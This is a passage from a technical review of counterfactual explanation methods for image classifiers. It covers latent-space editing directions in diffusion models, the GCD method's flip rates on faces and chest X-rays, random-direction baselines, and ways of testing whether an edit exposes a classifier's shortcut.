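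*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) adds some evidence from a different kind of model, one that generates paintings. The model's bottleneck activations formed separate clusters for different artists' styles at all four noise levels tested.

h-space is not compact, though. In the 256-pixel face model that Haas and colleagues used, h_t has 512 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers, and there is a new h_t at every step. Six steps' worth already equals the 196,608 numbers of the image. Nor do these numbers determine the image, since the U-Net also has connections that bypass the bottleneck. When Haas and colleagues swapped the activations of two generated people, high-level features such as gender swapped with them, but the backgrounds stayed where they were.

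### Finding directions without labels

Haas and colleagues then looked for directions without prompts or labels. One of their methods, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They generated many random faces, saved h_t for each, and computed the principal components separately at every timestep. The first components from all timesteps together form one editing direction, the second components form another, and so on. Several of these directions changed the pose, gender, age or smile. Random shifts of the same size hardly changed the faces, and larger random shifts ruined them.

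PCA mostly found changes that affect the whole face. For smaller ones, such as closing the eyes, Haas and colleagues analysed a single image. The Jacobian matrix

J_t = ∂ε_θ / ∂h_t

records how much each number in the predicted noise changes when each number in h_t changes. Its leading right singular vector is the shift that changes the prediction most for a given small size. The next singular vector is the most effective shift at right angles to the first. Since P_t depends on h_t only through the predicted noise, the same shifts also change the estimated clean image most.

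For this model the Jacobian would have more than six billion entries. To avoid computing it, Haas and colleagues start with a random vector and repeatedly multiply it by J_tᵀJ_t, which turns the vector towards that matrix's leading eigenvector. Automatic differentiation can do each multiplication without storing the Jacobian. The directions they found opened or closed the eyes and mouth and raised the eyebrows. A user can also mark a region of the picture, and the method then looks for shifts that change that region most.

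Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, wanted to edit the noisy image x_t itself. Ordinary distance is a bad guide there, as two changes of equal size can have very different effects on the content. They therefore measure a change v by how far it moves the bottleneck activations:

‖v‖² = vᵀ JᵀJ v, where J = ∂h_t / ∂x_t

This is called a pullback metric because it carries distances in h-space back to x_t. If two changes to x_t both have length 1, but one moves the activations by 5 and the other by 0.1, the first counts as 50 times longer. The length-1 changes that are longest under this metric are again singular vectors of a Jacobian, and they form a set of editing directions for that image.

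Adding v directly sometimes produced noisy images, so Park and colleagues instead added γ · [ε_θ(x_t + v) − ε_θ(x_t)], the scaled change v causes in the predicted noise, at a single timestep. Edits at step T changed coarse features such as age or species, while those at 0.6T changed finer ones, such as a facial expression or the colour of a nose.

### From one image to the next

The two Jacobian methods both start from one image, but their directions travel differently. Haas and colleagues added the same vector, at the same strength, to the activations of other faces and saw similar changes. The directions of Park and colleagues need converting for every new image, in three stages:

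1. Multiply v by the first image's Jacobian, which gives the corresponding change u in h-space.
2. Project u onto the space spanned by the new image's own leading directions in h-space.
3. Convert the result back into a change of the new image's x_t.

This worked well at step T but poorly at 0.6T. Park and colleagues compared the leading directions of 15 images in pairs and found that they were most alike at step T and became less alike as generation progressed. A shared direction for a coarse attribute thus seems easier to find than one for a fine detail. This is a drawback for auditors, because a shortcut can be as small as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray.

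The type of image also matters. Faces in these datasets are cropped so that the eyes and mouth sit in roughly the same places. Haas and colleagues found that their unsupervised directions in models of churches and bedrooms had various effects but were harder to interpret. Even with faces, someone has to look at the results and name them, which *SCALEX* (2025) identifies as an obstacle to using such methods at scale.

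### Entanglement inherited from the training photographs

A direction can transfer perfectly and still change several attributes. For example, Park and colleagues show a beard direction that also turns a woman into a man. They attribute this to the dataset, in which women rarely have beards.

Haas and colleagues measured the problem. They labelled generated faces with an existing attribute classifier, averaged the differences in h-space between faces with and without each attribute, and used CLIP to score how much each resulting direction changed five attributes. They then removed the overlap with the other four directions. For two directions v₁ and v₂, the corrected version of v₁ is

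v₁ − [(v₁ · v₂) / ‖v₂‖²] · v₂

which is at right angles to v₂. The table shows the average change in the intended attribute and the largest change in any other.

| Direction | Intended, before | Largest other, before | Intended, after | Largest other, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
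| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

Before the correction, the glasses direction changed the age score twice as much as the glasses score. The exact ratio isn't very informative, because CLIP's scores for different attributes may not be on the same scale, but the direction clearly changed much more than glasses. The correction helped in every row, though with the glasses direction the hat score still rose almost as much as the glasses score. The correction also works only for attributes that somebody has thought of and found a direction for. Li and Xu's penalty had the same limitation.

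### Whose directions are these?

None of the methods so far uses the classifier that an auditor wants to explain, so they would find the same directions whichever classifier was being audited. The principal components describe how generated faces vary, and the Jacobians describe what most changes the generator's computations. Preechakul and colleagues' logistic regressions are trained on human labels, so the smile direction reflects which photographs people labelled as smiling.

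An auditor can apply each direction and record how often the classifier's prediction flips, but the features the classifier relies on may not be among those that vary most in the generator. Head pose, for example, is a prominent direction in h-space but may be irrelevant to a blond-hair classifier, while the feature that matters could rank much lower.

### Atad and colleagues: taking the direction from a predictor

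Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, closed this gap for one special kind of predictor. They trained DiffAEs on unlabelled medical images, then used labelled images to fit a linear predictor to the 512 numbers of z_sem. The predictor's decision boundary is a hyperplane with normal vector n, and the signed distance of a code z from it is

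dist(z) = (n · z + b) / ‖n‖

To make a counterfactual, they reflect the code to the other side of the boundary and decode it with the original x_T:

z′ = z − 2 · dist(z) · n / ‖n‖

(The published equation omits the factor n / ‖n‖, which the reflection needs.) A vertebra 1.5 units on the healthy side moves 3 units and ends up 1.5 units on the fractured side. The direction is the same for every image and comes from the predictor. If the predictor scores the edited code directly, the reflection flips every prediction by construction, so the edited image is informative but a flip rate of 100% would not be.

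They fitted a second regression that converts the distance into a severity grade. Inverting that regression gives the distance to move to produce an image of, say, a severe fracture.

A linear predictor is worth explaining only if it predicts well. For each condition, the table compares the AUROC of the better of two linear predictors with that of DenseNet121, a standard network trained from scratch on the images.

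| Condition | Linear predictor on z_sem | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|
| Fractured vertebra | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Degenerated spinal disc | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Swelling around a brain tumour | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Working on the codes seems to sacrifice little performance, although neither approach did much better than guessing on the brain scans. Grading fractures was harder. The best linear predictor reached an F1 score of 0.59 and DenseNet121 reached 0.65, where 1 is perfect.

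When Atad and colleagues pushed vertebrae far in the healthy direction, a lung appeared in the image. Fractures are more common in the lower back than higher up, next to the lungs, and the semantic codes cluster by position in the spine. The predictor had apparently learned that a vertebra near a lung is probably healthy. Position isn't part of the definition of a fracture, so this is a good candidate for a shortcut. In another example, the central vertebra, which was the one being graded, stayed the same as the severity grade changed, but the vertebra above it changed.

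The appearance of the lung is still not proof, because it followed a large move beyond the ordinary range of the edit, and the vertebra also changed shape. A clinician who reviewed other examples found problems with the edits. A disc that should have shown the most severe grade looked only mildly degenerated, and removing eye disease also blurred the retina.

The larger restriction is that Atad and colleagues' method needs a linear predictor built on z_sem, because it takes the direction from the predictor's weights. Most classifiers take pixels as input and are not linear, so their weights don't provide such a direction. The g-directions of 2024 instead use a gradient at one source image.

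## 2024: One direction, found from one image, that flips a dataset

Earlier work had found directions in DiffAE's semantic code, z_sem, that add a moustache or a smile to any face. Sobieski and Biecek asked whether the same space has directions that change a particular classifier's decision for every image. They presented their answer, Global Counterfactual Directions (GCD), at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024. On their poster, they reason that neural networks tend to use patterns that recur throughout the training data, so counterfactuals for different images may have something in common.

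To find such a direction, GCD estimates the gradient of the counterfactual loss with respect to z_sem from many examples. Computing the gradient directly would require white-box access to the classifier and backpropagating through hundreds of denoising steps. GCD assumes black-box access, so its user can only submit images and read the scores.

### Probing the classifier around one photograph

The procedure needs a trained DiffAE and one photograph x, the source image.

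1. Encode x. The encoder computes z_sem, and 100 steps of DDIM inversion recover the noise code, z_T.
2. Draw a random vector δ from a ball of radius 4 and add it to z_sem.
3. Decode z_sem + δ with the original z_T, using 250 denoising steps. This produces x̃, a variation on the source photograph.
4. Record the classifier's score f(x̃) and the LPIPS distance s(x, x̃).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.
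6. Train a small network, the proxy, to predict both numbers from the latent code.

Because z_T stays fixed, the image depends only on z_sem. The proxy can therefore replace the decoder, the classifier and LPIPS with a single function that is easy to differentiate, which takes the 512 numbers in z_sem and predicts the classifier's score and the LPIPS distance. It has five layers, with 512, 256, 128, 64 and 2 units, and sigmoid activations. Training minimises the sum of the two predictions' squared errors and stops once the error on held-out examples no longer improves.

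Sobieski and Biecek tried balls of radius 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Radius 1 gave the highest counterfactual loss. Radii 6 and 8 did well with few examples, but radius 4 gave the lowest loss once there were enough.

In 512 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so if the perturbations fill the ball evenly, more than 99% of them have a length between 3.96 and 4. That length is spread over 512 dimensions, so a typical perturbation moves only about 4/√512 ≈ 0.18 along any given direction. The proxy is therefore trained on images that differ from the source in many small ways, with hardly any examples of a large move along one direction.

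### The g-direction

The g-direction is the gradient of the estimated counterfactual loss at the source image:

d_g = ∇ [ p_f(z_sem) + λ · p_s(z_sem) ]

Here p_f and p_s are the proxy's two outputs, and λ is 1. The gradient points towards higher loss, so an edit moves the opposite way. The method rescales the direction to length 1, which makes step sizes comparable between directions.

The LPIPS term should contribute almost nothing to this gradient, because the distance from the source image is smallest at the source image itself, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. The g-direction should therefore come almost entirely from the classifier's score, and λ should mainly affect how far the code moves later. However, the proxy only approximates LPIPS, so its slope there won't be exactly zero.

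### The h-directions

A gradient provides only one direction. To find more, Sobieski and Biecek compute the Hessian of the same estimated loss:

H = ∇² [ p_f(z_sem) + λ · p_s(z_sem) ]

H is a 512 by 512 matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each entry measures how the slope along one coordinate changes as another coordinate changes. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular to one another, and each eigenvalue measures the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. The h-directions are these eigenvectors, sorted by the absolute value of their eigenvalues.

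As a made-up example, take a latent code with only two numbers, a and b, and let the loss near the source image be

L = 1 − 2a − 1.5b²

At a = b = 0, the gradient is −2 along a and zero along b. Yet moving one unit along b in either direction lowers the loss from 1 to −0.5. The Hessian's only non-zero entry is −3, for b, so the top h-direction is along b.

If the formula had +1.5b², the eigenvalue would be +3 and b would still rank first, although every move along it would raise the loss. A direction with a large eigenvalue is therefore not always useful. LPIPS makes this more likely to matter because it curves upwards around the source image, so a direction that changes the picture quickly can get a large eigenvalue even if the classifier hardly responds to it.

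The Hessian is useful only if the proxy is smooth. A network with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, consists of linear pieces with constant slopes, so its Hessian is zero everywhere except at the joins, where it doesn't exist. The sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), is curved everywhere except at its midpoint, so a sigmoid network generally has a Hessian worth analysing. Sobieski and Biecek don't give this reason for choosing the sigmoid. They report that other activation functions made no difference to performance, which is plausible for g-directions, but h-directions could not come from a pure ReLU network.

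The proxy also saves a lot of computation. A symmetric 512 by 512 matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and estimating them directly from small changes to the code would take at least that many decoded images. GCD uses about 8,000, which is too few to determine every entry, so the h-directions probably depend partly on the form of the proxy. Changing the number or size of the proxy's layers had no significant effect on performance, but the directions may still have changed.

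### Moving a new photograph

GCD explains the classifier's decision on a new photograph without training another proxy. It encodes the photograph, tries 128 evenly spaced step sizes between 0 and 3, and keeps the image with the lowest counterfactual loss. For images whose prediction flipped, Sobieski and Biecek plotted the classifier's probability against the step size and found that the probability fell smoothly along the g-direction.

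The published description doesn't explain how the method chooses a direction's sign. If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, but a search over positive steps tries only one of them. The sign also matters for the g-direction, since a direction that makes young faces look old shouldn't make old faces look young. The plots include faces from both classes, so the method presumably reverses the direction for one of them. If so, "one direction" means one line through the latent space, along which the two classes move in opposite directions.

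### What it costs

To see how many examples the proxy needs, Sobieski and Biecek trained it repeatedly, adding 1,024 examples each time. The counterfactual loss levelled off after about eight rounds, or 8,192 examples, and even the first round came close. At 250 denoising steps per image, the costs are as follows:

| | Images decoded | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the directions | 8,192 | 2,048,000 |
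| Explaining one new photograph | 128 | 32,000 |
| Explaining 1,000 new photographs | 128,000 | 32,000,000 |

Encoding adds another 100 steps per photograph. Choosing the step size for 64 photographs takes as much computation as finding the directions, so for a large dataset most of the computing time goes into the search over α. Using one fixed step size for all images would avoid nearly all of this computation but would probably lower the flip rate. The table also shows the number of queries to the classifier, one per decoded image. An auditor using a commercial service would pay for about 136,000 queries to explain 1,000 photographs.

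None of this includes training the DiffAE. Sobieski and Biecek used an existing model trained on FFHQ for CelebA-HQ, and trained their own for CelebA and the X-rays. Their "one image" claim covers only the image needed to probe the classifier. The DiffAE must still be trained on many similar images, though these need no labels.

### Flip rates on faces

Sobieski and Biecek compared GCD mainly with TIME, which they considered the only earlier black-box method for generating counterfactuals of this kind. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, describes TIME, which is built on Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text prompts. TIME learns new "words" for its prompts. Some describe the training images in general, and others describe the images the classifier assigns to each class. To edit a photograph, TIME inverts it into noise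 with a prompt containing the words for its current class, then denoises it with the words for the other class. TIME needs the classifier's training images, whereas GCD can use a generator trained on a different collection.

The comparison also includes two white-box methods based on diffusion models. DiME guides the denoising with the classifier's gradients, while ACE uses an adversarial attack to find what to change. The table gives results on CelebA-HQ and includes only the version of ACE that changed fewer attributes.

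| | Flip rate, age | Flip rate, smile | Attributes changed, age | Attributes changed, smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCD, one g-direction | 96.0% | 97.5% | 4.51 | 2.84 |
| TIME | 89.9% | 97.1% | 4.19 | 2.97 |
| ACE | 95.0% | 95.0% | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| DiME | 97.0% | 97.0% | 2.10 | 2.63 |

On the lower-resolution CelebA images, the g-directions flipped 96.0% of age predictions and 97.2% of smile predictions, compared with 99.0% and 97.2% for DiME. This is an impressive result for a single direction, since white-box methods like DiME compute a separate edit for each image.

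GCD's lead over TIME is large on age but too small to mean much on smile. Flip rates also depend on how strongly a method edits the image. When Jeanneret and colleagues varied TIME's settings on 1,000 images for the smile classifier, the flip rate rose from 30.1% to 95.0%, while the similarity between the original and edited faces fell from 0.90 to 0.63. In its main evaluation, TIME starts with a mild setting and tries up to three stronger ones if the prediction doesn't flip. GCD has 128 attempts, though its loss penalises strong edits.

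GCD preserved identity much better than TIME when editing age. A face-recognition network judged 99.0% of GCD's edited faces to be the same person as the original, compared with 79.3% for TIME. GCD's images were also more realistic according to the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's activations on two sets of images, with lower scores being better. GCD's FID for age was 9.47, compared with 20.9 for TIME. ACE scored 5.31, but largely because its last step restores most of the original pixels. Jeanneret and colleagues report that ACE's FID is 24.6 without that step.

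The attribute counts are less favourable. A second network detected 4.51 changed facial attributes per face for the age direction, about three times as many as for ACE. Some of these changes may be legitimate, since a face that looks older might have both grey hair and bags under the eyes. Another measure, correlation difference, accounts for attributes that tend to occur together. On this measure, GCD has the best result for age, at 3.92, but the worst for smile, at 3.74 compared with 1.82 for DiME. The smile direction therefore seems to change features other than the smile, even though it flips nearly every prediction.

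### Chest X-rays, and what the h-directions add

Closely cropped faces are an easy case for a shared direction. Sobieski and Biecek also tested GCD on CheXpert, a collection of about 200,000 chest X-rays. They used a classifier for several findings, including atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and "support devices" (objects such as tubes and pacemakers).

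The last column of the table combines the remaining h-directions by choosing, for each image, the edit with the lowest counterfactual loss.

| Finding | g-direction | Best h-direction | Other h-directions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 91.4% | 81.2% | 62.7% |
| Pleural effusion | 91.1% | 86.3% | 66.6% |
| Support devices | 89.4% | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Atelectasis | 78.3% | 99.2% | 43.1% |
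| Lung lesion | 74.7% | 55.2% | 52.4% |

The g-directions flipped about 90% of predictions for three findings and about 75% for the other two. A lung lesion can be small and appear in many places, so a single edit may be less able to add or remove it everywhere. Sobieski and Biecek don't test this explanation.

Atelectasis is the exception. Its fourth h-direction by eigenvalue had a flip rate 21 percentage points higher than the g-direction's. The g-direction is only the direction of steepest descent around one source image, so it may not work best for other images or for large steps. Picking the best of several h-directions after seeing their flip rates also makes the winner look somewhat better than it would on new images, but the gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

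On faces, the best h-direction flipped between 91.2% and 95.1% of predictions, depending on the dataset and class. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, the top three flipped 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7%. The other twelve together flipped 94.1%, slightly less than the 97.5% flipped by the single g-direction. Directions lower on the list tended to flip fewer predictions, but the decline was uneven, and for smiles on CelebA-HQ the rate rose and fell from one direction to the next.

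Sobieski and Biecek mainly use h-directions to give several explanations of the same prediction. In their pictures, the h-directions for smiling changed the cheeks and mouth in different ways, and those for age had different effects on skin tone, eyes and the type of glasses. They measured this variety by the LPIPS distance between counterfactuals of the same image, and often found larger distances than for ACE. LPIPS doesn't take the classifier into account, so some of the variety may come from changes that don't affect the prediction. Directions that are perpendicular in the latent space also don't necessarily change separate visible attributes.

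### Same flip rate, different edits

Sobieski and Biecek checked whether a direction depends heavily on the photograph it was found from. For each face classifier, they chose five arbitrary source images, trained a proxy on each, and tested the resulting g-directions on 128 images.

| | Mean flip rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, age | 96.4% | 0.8 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 95.8% | 1.2 |
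| CelebA, smile | 95.4% | 0.9 |
| CelebA, age | 95.1% | 1.1 |

One face in 128 is 0.8 percentage points, so the flip rates typically differed by only one or two faces. The edits differed much more. When Sobieski and Biecek applied g-directions from different sources to the same face, all the age directions changed the skin in some way, but their effects on the eyes and chin varied. An auditor who starts from a different photograph could therefore get nearly the same flip rate but a different account of what the classifier uses.

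A simple geometric model may help explain this. Suppose a classifier's score depends only on how far the latent code moves along one direction, n, and a face must move one unit along n to change class. A search with steps of up to 3 units can then flip the face along any direction whose cosine with n is at least 1/3. Two such directions can be nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of only 1/9 between them. Both flip the prediction, but most of the movement in each edit has no effect on the score. Up to nine mutually perpendicular directions could flip the face, so it is unsurprising that several h-directions nearly match the g-direction's flip rate.

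If real classifiers were this simple, an exact gradient would point along n for every source image. The visible differences suggest that the classifier's response varies across the latent space, that the proxy's estimates are rough, or both. The response is evidently similar enough across faces for a direction estimated from one face to work on others, but that direction isn't necessarily unique.

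The same direction can also change different faces in different ways. The age direction mainly altered the upper lip on two men, possibly because of moustaches, but the skin and mouth area on a woman. To summarise such edits, Sobieski and Biecek averaged the pixel changes over a set of faces to produce a map for each direction. The age direction mostly affected the eyebrows, the mouth area and the left side of the chin, while the smile direction mostly affected the lips and teeth. These maps show where a direction usually acts, but not whether the direction adds a moustache or wrinkles there, or whether it does the same thing to each face.

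Later that year, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, argued that entangled edits make it almost impossible to tell why a prediction changed. In their example, another method turned a jay into a bulbul by changing the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch, and even the copyright caption. They proposed choosing a region beforehand and regenerating only that part of the image. If the prediction flips when only the head has changed, something about the head must be responsible. This explains a single image more clearly, but the explanation is local again, and it can't separate two attributes in the same region, such as a moustache and the shape of the lip beneath it.

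### Other generators and unfamiliar images

GCD needs a generator with a fairly short latent code that captures the content of an image, but the generator doesn't have to be a diffusion model. Sobieski and Biecek tried GCD on CelebA-HQ with StyleGAN-XL, a later version of StyleGAN, and with ALAE, an autoencoder that uses adversarial training. They kept the settings from their DiffAE experiments and reported results for the best g-direction and for all the h-directions combined.

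| | Flip rate, age (g / h) | Flip rate, smile (g / h) | Accepted as the same person, smile (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAE | 96.0% / – | 97.5% / – | 99.0% |
| StyleGAN-XL | 76% / 72% | 92% / 62% | 79.2% |
| ALAE | 71% / 72% | 98% / 74% | 72.1% |

For smiles, ALAE has a slightly higher flip rate than DiffAE, but in more than a quarter of cases the face-recognition network no longer recognised the person. A counterfactual that looks like somebody else isn't much use as an explanation. Sobieski and Biecek attribute the poorer results of both generators mainly to weaker image generation and reconstruction. The settings may also have contributed, because a ball of radius 4 may not suit another model's latent space.

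They also used the DiffAE they had trained on CelebA faces to edit photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images of objects and animals. The classifier was a ResNet50. The g-directions flipped 91% of predictions from military uniform to pyjamas, 90% from cowboy hat to sombrero and 88% from banjo to acoustic guitar. The h-directions flipped 85%, 81% and 79%.

Sobieski and Biecek take this as evidence that GCD works even when the generator's training images don't represent the test images. The result also calls for caution, because an autoencoder trained on faces will have had examples of people in hats but little opportunity to learn the difference between a banjo and a guitar. Much of the detail may come from the noise code, as with the horse that Preechakul and colleagues reconstructed with a face model. Moving z_sem may therefore flip the prediction without adding anything like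 a guitar to the image. Shrinking the photographs to 128 by 128 pixels and enlarging them again also removes fine detail, which could weaken the original prediction before any edit.

### BB-LIG: a heatmap of the edit

Some of the changes along a direction may not affect the classifier at all. To filter them out, Sobieski and Biecek designed Black-Box Latent Integrated Gradients (BB-LIG), which produces a heatmap of the pixels that supposedly mattered. Starting from a photograph x, BB-LIG moves along a direction until the classifier's output is about zero, which yields a baseline image x′. It also decodes a series of images x̃_k along the way. The attribution of pixel i is

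BB-LIG_i(x) = (1/m) · (x_i − x′_i) · Σ_k [ f(x̃_(k+1)) − f(x̃_k) ] / [ x̃_(k+1),i − x̃_(k),i ]

with a term set to zero if the pixel doesn't change in that step. The fraction replaces the gradient that a white-box method would use, but it isn't the effect of one pixel, because its numerator is the change in score from editing the whole image. Suppose that a pixel on the teeth and a pixel on a hair clip both change at a constant rate, the first by a lot and the second by a little. The size of each pixel's change cancels out, and both get the same attribution, f(x) − f(x′), even if the classifier ignores the hair clip. Differences in the heatmap can arise only because pixels change unevenly or not at all in some steps. In one smile example the results looked sensible: the direction had also altered a hair clip, the eyes and the nose, and BB-LIG highlighted mainly the teeth and the tip of the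 nose. The heatmaps were more concise than plain maps of the pixel differences for all nine combinations of dataset and class, but a concise heatmap can still highlight the wrong pixels.

### No test with a known shortcut

Sobieski and Biecek measure how often predictions flip and how good the edited images are. They don't test whether GCD can recover a known shortcut, whereas Li and Xu planted biases to test whether their own method could find them. The face and X-ray classifiers in the GCD experiments came from earlier studies, with no record of which shortcuts they had learned. The moustache explanation comes from looking at edited faces, and no separate experiment tests it by adding a moustache without changing the rest of the face.

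CheXpert would suit such a test because it has labels for support devices. A researcher could train a classifier on a sample in which most patients with pleural effusion also have a chest tube. They could then run GCD from several source images and count how often the edit adds or removes a tube while leaving the fluid unchanged. A second classifier, trained on a balanced sample, would be the control.

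More recent work hasn't filled the gap. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) groups GCD with TIME and other fast methods, which it describes as finding one edit direction per classifier and being unable to deliberately separate or diversify the changes. The claim of a single direction overlooks GCD's h-directions, although these aren't guaranteed to change one attribute at a time. The paper's benchmark represents the whole group with a plain diffusion autoencoder, so it doesn't test GCD itself.

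## What a high flip rate does and does not show

A direction that flips 96% of age predictions may reveal a systematic flaw in the classifier, such as a shortcut, but the high flip rate has other possible explanations. The steps may be so long that almost any direction would flip the predictions, or the edit may change the very feature that the label describes. The edit may also change several features at once, or leave traces that affect the classifier but that no viewer would notice. An auditor can test for each of these, usually with much less effort than training a generator takes.

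### How far a direction has to go

The geometric model that helped explain GCD's similar flip rates also works for images at any distance from the decision boundary. It idealises the classifier's score as a linear function of the latent code:

f(z) = w · z + b

If w has length 1, the size of the score is the distance between the code and the decision boundary. Call this distance the image's margin, m. Now take a direction d, also of length 1, at an angle θ to w. Since w · d = cos θ, a step of size α along d changes the score by α · cos θ. If the step goes towards the boundary, the prediction flips once

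α > m / |cos θ|

If α has no limit, every direction that is not exactly perpendicular to w flips every image, so we would learn nothing about the classifier from a flip rate of 100%.

With a limit, the direction flips only the images whose margin is smaller than the limit times |cos θ|. GCD's limit is 3, so a direction with a cosine of 0.5 flips images with margins up to 1.5. A random direction in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√512 ≈ 0.044, ignoring its sign, and flips margins up to about 0.13. (This is the root mean square; the plain average is 0.035.)

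The table applies this to two made-up datasets. In one, the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, and in the other between 0 and 0.15.

| Cosine with w | Largest margin flipped | Flip rate, margins up to 1.5 | Flip rate, margins up to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.044 (typical random direction) | 0.13 | 9% | 88% |

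In the second dataset, a flip rate of 88% shows only that the images lie close to the classifier's decision boundary. Published flip rates don't come with the images' distances from that boundary, so readers can't tell which of the two datasets a real dataset resembles.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for changes to an image's pixels. If the classifier is linear, a random direction in d dimensions reaches the boundary after about √d times the shortest distance to it. The proof also covers curved boundaries that are nearly flat. For a single random direction in 512 dimensions, it requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 2,560 times the image's distance from the boundary. Although this condition is strict, they found their estimates very accurate for deep networks.

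It is less clear how well the argument applies to GCD, where the latent code passes through a decoder before it reaches the classifier. The decoder may make the classifier's decision boundary curved in latent space, and a long step may produce an image that is no longer a face. The linear model is a good reason to measure the flip rate of random directions, but it can't predict what that rate will be.

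### Random directions as a baseline

Sobieski and Biecek limit the step size but report no flip rate for random directions. An auditor could measure one by drawing 100 random vectors of length 1 and applying each to the same photographs, with the same step sizes and the same rule for choosing the sign. A single random vector isn't enough, because some lie much closer to w than others.

If a method picks the best of several directions, the baseline has to do the same. In 512 dimensions, the best of 12 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.084 with w, nearly twice that of a single one. A method that can combine directions freely has an even bigger advantage. According to Fawzi and colleagues' result, a search through all combinations of k random directions needs a step of about √(d/k) times the shortest distance. For k = 12 and d = 512, that is 6.5 times, compared with 22.6 times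 for one direction.

Sobieski and Biecek found that flip rates varied between h-directions on faces but were roughly constant on the chest X-rays in CheXpert. This may be because the classifier responds to many different features of an X-ray, or because the X-rays lie so close to the decision boundary that random directions would flip nearly as many predictions.

If random steps of the same length also flip many predictions, the classifier may be reacting to damage to the image. This is a particular risk when the classes are unequal. About 85% of CelebA's training photographs show people who are not blond, so a classifier might well label anything unfamiliar "not blond". An auditor should also test edits from "not blond" to "blond".

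A direction whose flip rate is clearly above the baseline shows that the classifier responds in a similar way across the dataset, but not what it responds to.

### Has the true label changed?

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes true counterfactuals from false ones. A counterfactual is true if the edit changed the feature that the label describes, such as hair colour, and false if the prediction flipped although that feature stayed the same. Despite their name, false counterfactuals are what an auditor is looking for. For example, when the paper's search method edits photographs of blond women, it sometimes produces blond men, which shows that the classifier uses gender.

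They consider three kinds of judge, which they call teachers:

- A person compares the original with the edited image. This needs knowledge of the subject but none of machine learning. It becomes impractical for thousands of images.
- An oracle, which is a classifier trained on data without the misleading correlation, labels the edited image.
- An automatic analyser uses a map of the objects in the image to check properties such as whether the edit changed a meaningful segment.

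The oracle is the most convenient option, but training one requires data that lack the correlation, and these are hard to find without knowing what the correlation is. For an unknown shortcut, people will usually have to judge the first batch of images, and an oracle can take over once they suspect what the shortcut is.

It would be best to show people the edited images one at a time, mixed with unedited ones, and simply ask whether each person is blond. People who know an image has been edited may find a difference in shade that they would otherwise ignore. For labels such as age, the answers will be less clear, because people, too, may judge a man with a moustache to be older.

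### Several changes at once

Even if the hair stays blond, the edit may change gender, age and make-up together. One way to detect this is to run a network that recognises many attributes on the image before and after the edit. Bender and colleagues, in their work on design criteria for counterfactuals, turn the differences Δ into a sparsity score:

Sparsity = 1 − average(|Δ|) / max(|Δ|)

The average leaves out the largest change. A score of 1 means only one attribute changed, and 0 means all changed equally. For faces, the score uses the outputs of a network trained on CelebA's 40 attributes.

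With that many attributes, a high score can hide a large change to a second attribute. Suppose an edit changes the beard output by 0.8 and the hair-colour output by 0.7, and leaves the other 38 unchanged. The average is 0.7/39 ≈ 0.018, so the sparsity is 0.98, even though an auditor could not tell which of the two changes flipped the prediction. Looking at the attributes individually is safer, starting with the one that the label describes.

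The attribute network may also rely on shortcuts. If it was trained on CelebA, where few men are blond, its output for "blond" may fall when a beard appears, even if the hair has not changed. The auditor would then mistake a false counterfactual for a true one, so people should check a sample of the images.

To find out which change matters, the auditor can make each one separately, for example with directions computed from labelled photographs. Suppose changing only the hair flips 10% of predictions, changing only the gender flips 85%, and changing both flips 95%. Gender would then account for most of the effect. If neither change did much alone but both together flipped 95%, the classifier would be responding to the combination, and calling either one the shortcut would be misleading.

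### Edits that work like adversarial noise

A single change can flip most of a dataset without altering anything that a viewer could name. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one faint pattern of pixel changes, v, that would change the label of almost any photograph. In one version, no pixel value could change by more than 10, when the largest value in an image is about 250 on average. Their algorithm builds the pattern step by step:

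1. Start with v = 0 and go through a set of 10,000 training images.
2. If an image keeps its label when v is added, find the smallest further change that would flip it, and add that change to v.
3. If v now exceeds the limit, replace it with the closest pattern that doesn't.
4. Repeat until v flips enough of the images.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" tested its patterns on 50,000 photographs that were not used to compute them. A single, almost invisible pattern flipped between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. Of five such patterns computed for one network, no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. Another experiment fixed only the pattern's direction and used the smallest step that flipped each image's label, which is similar to what GCD does in latent space.

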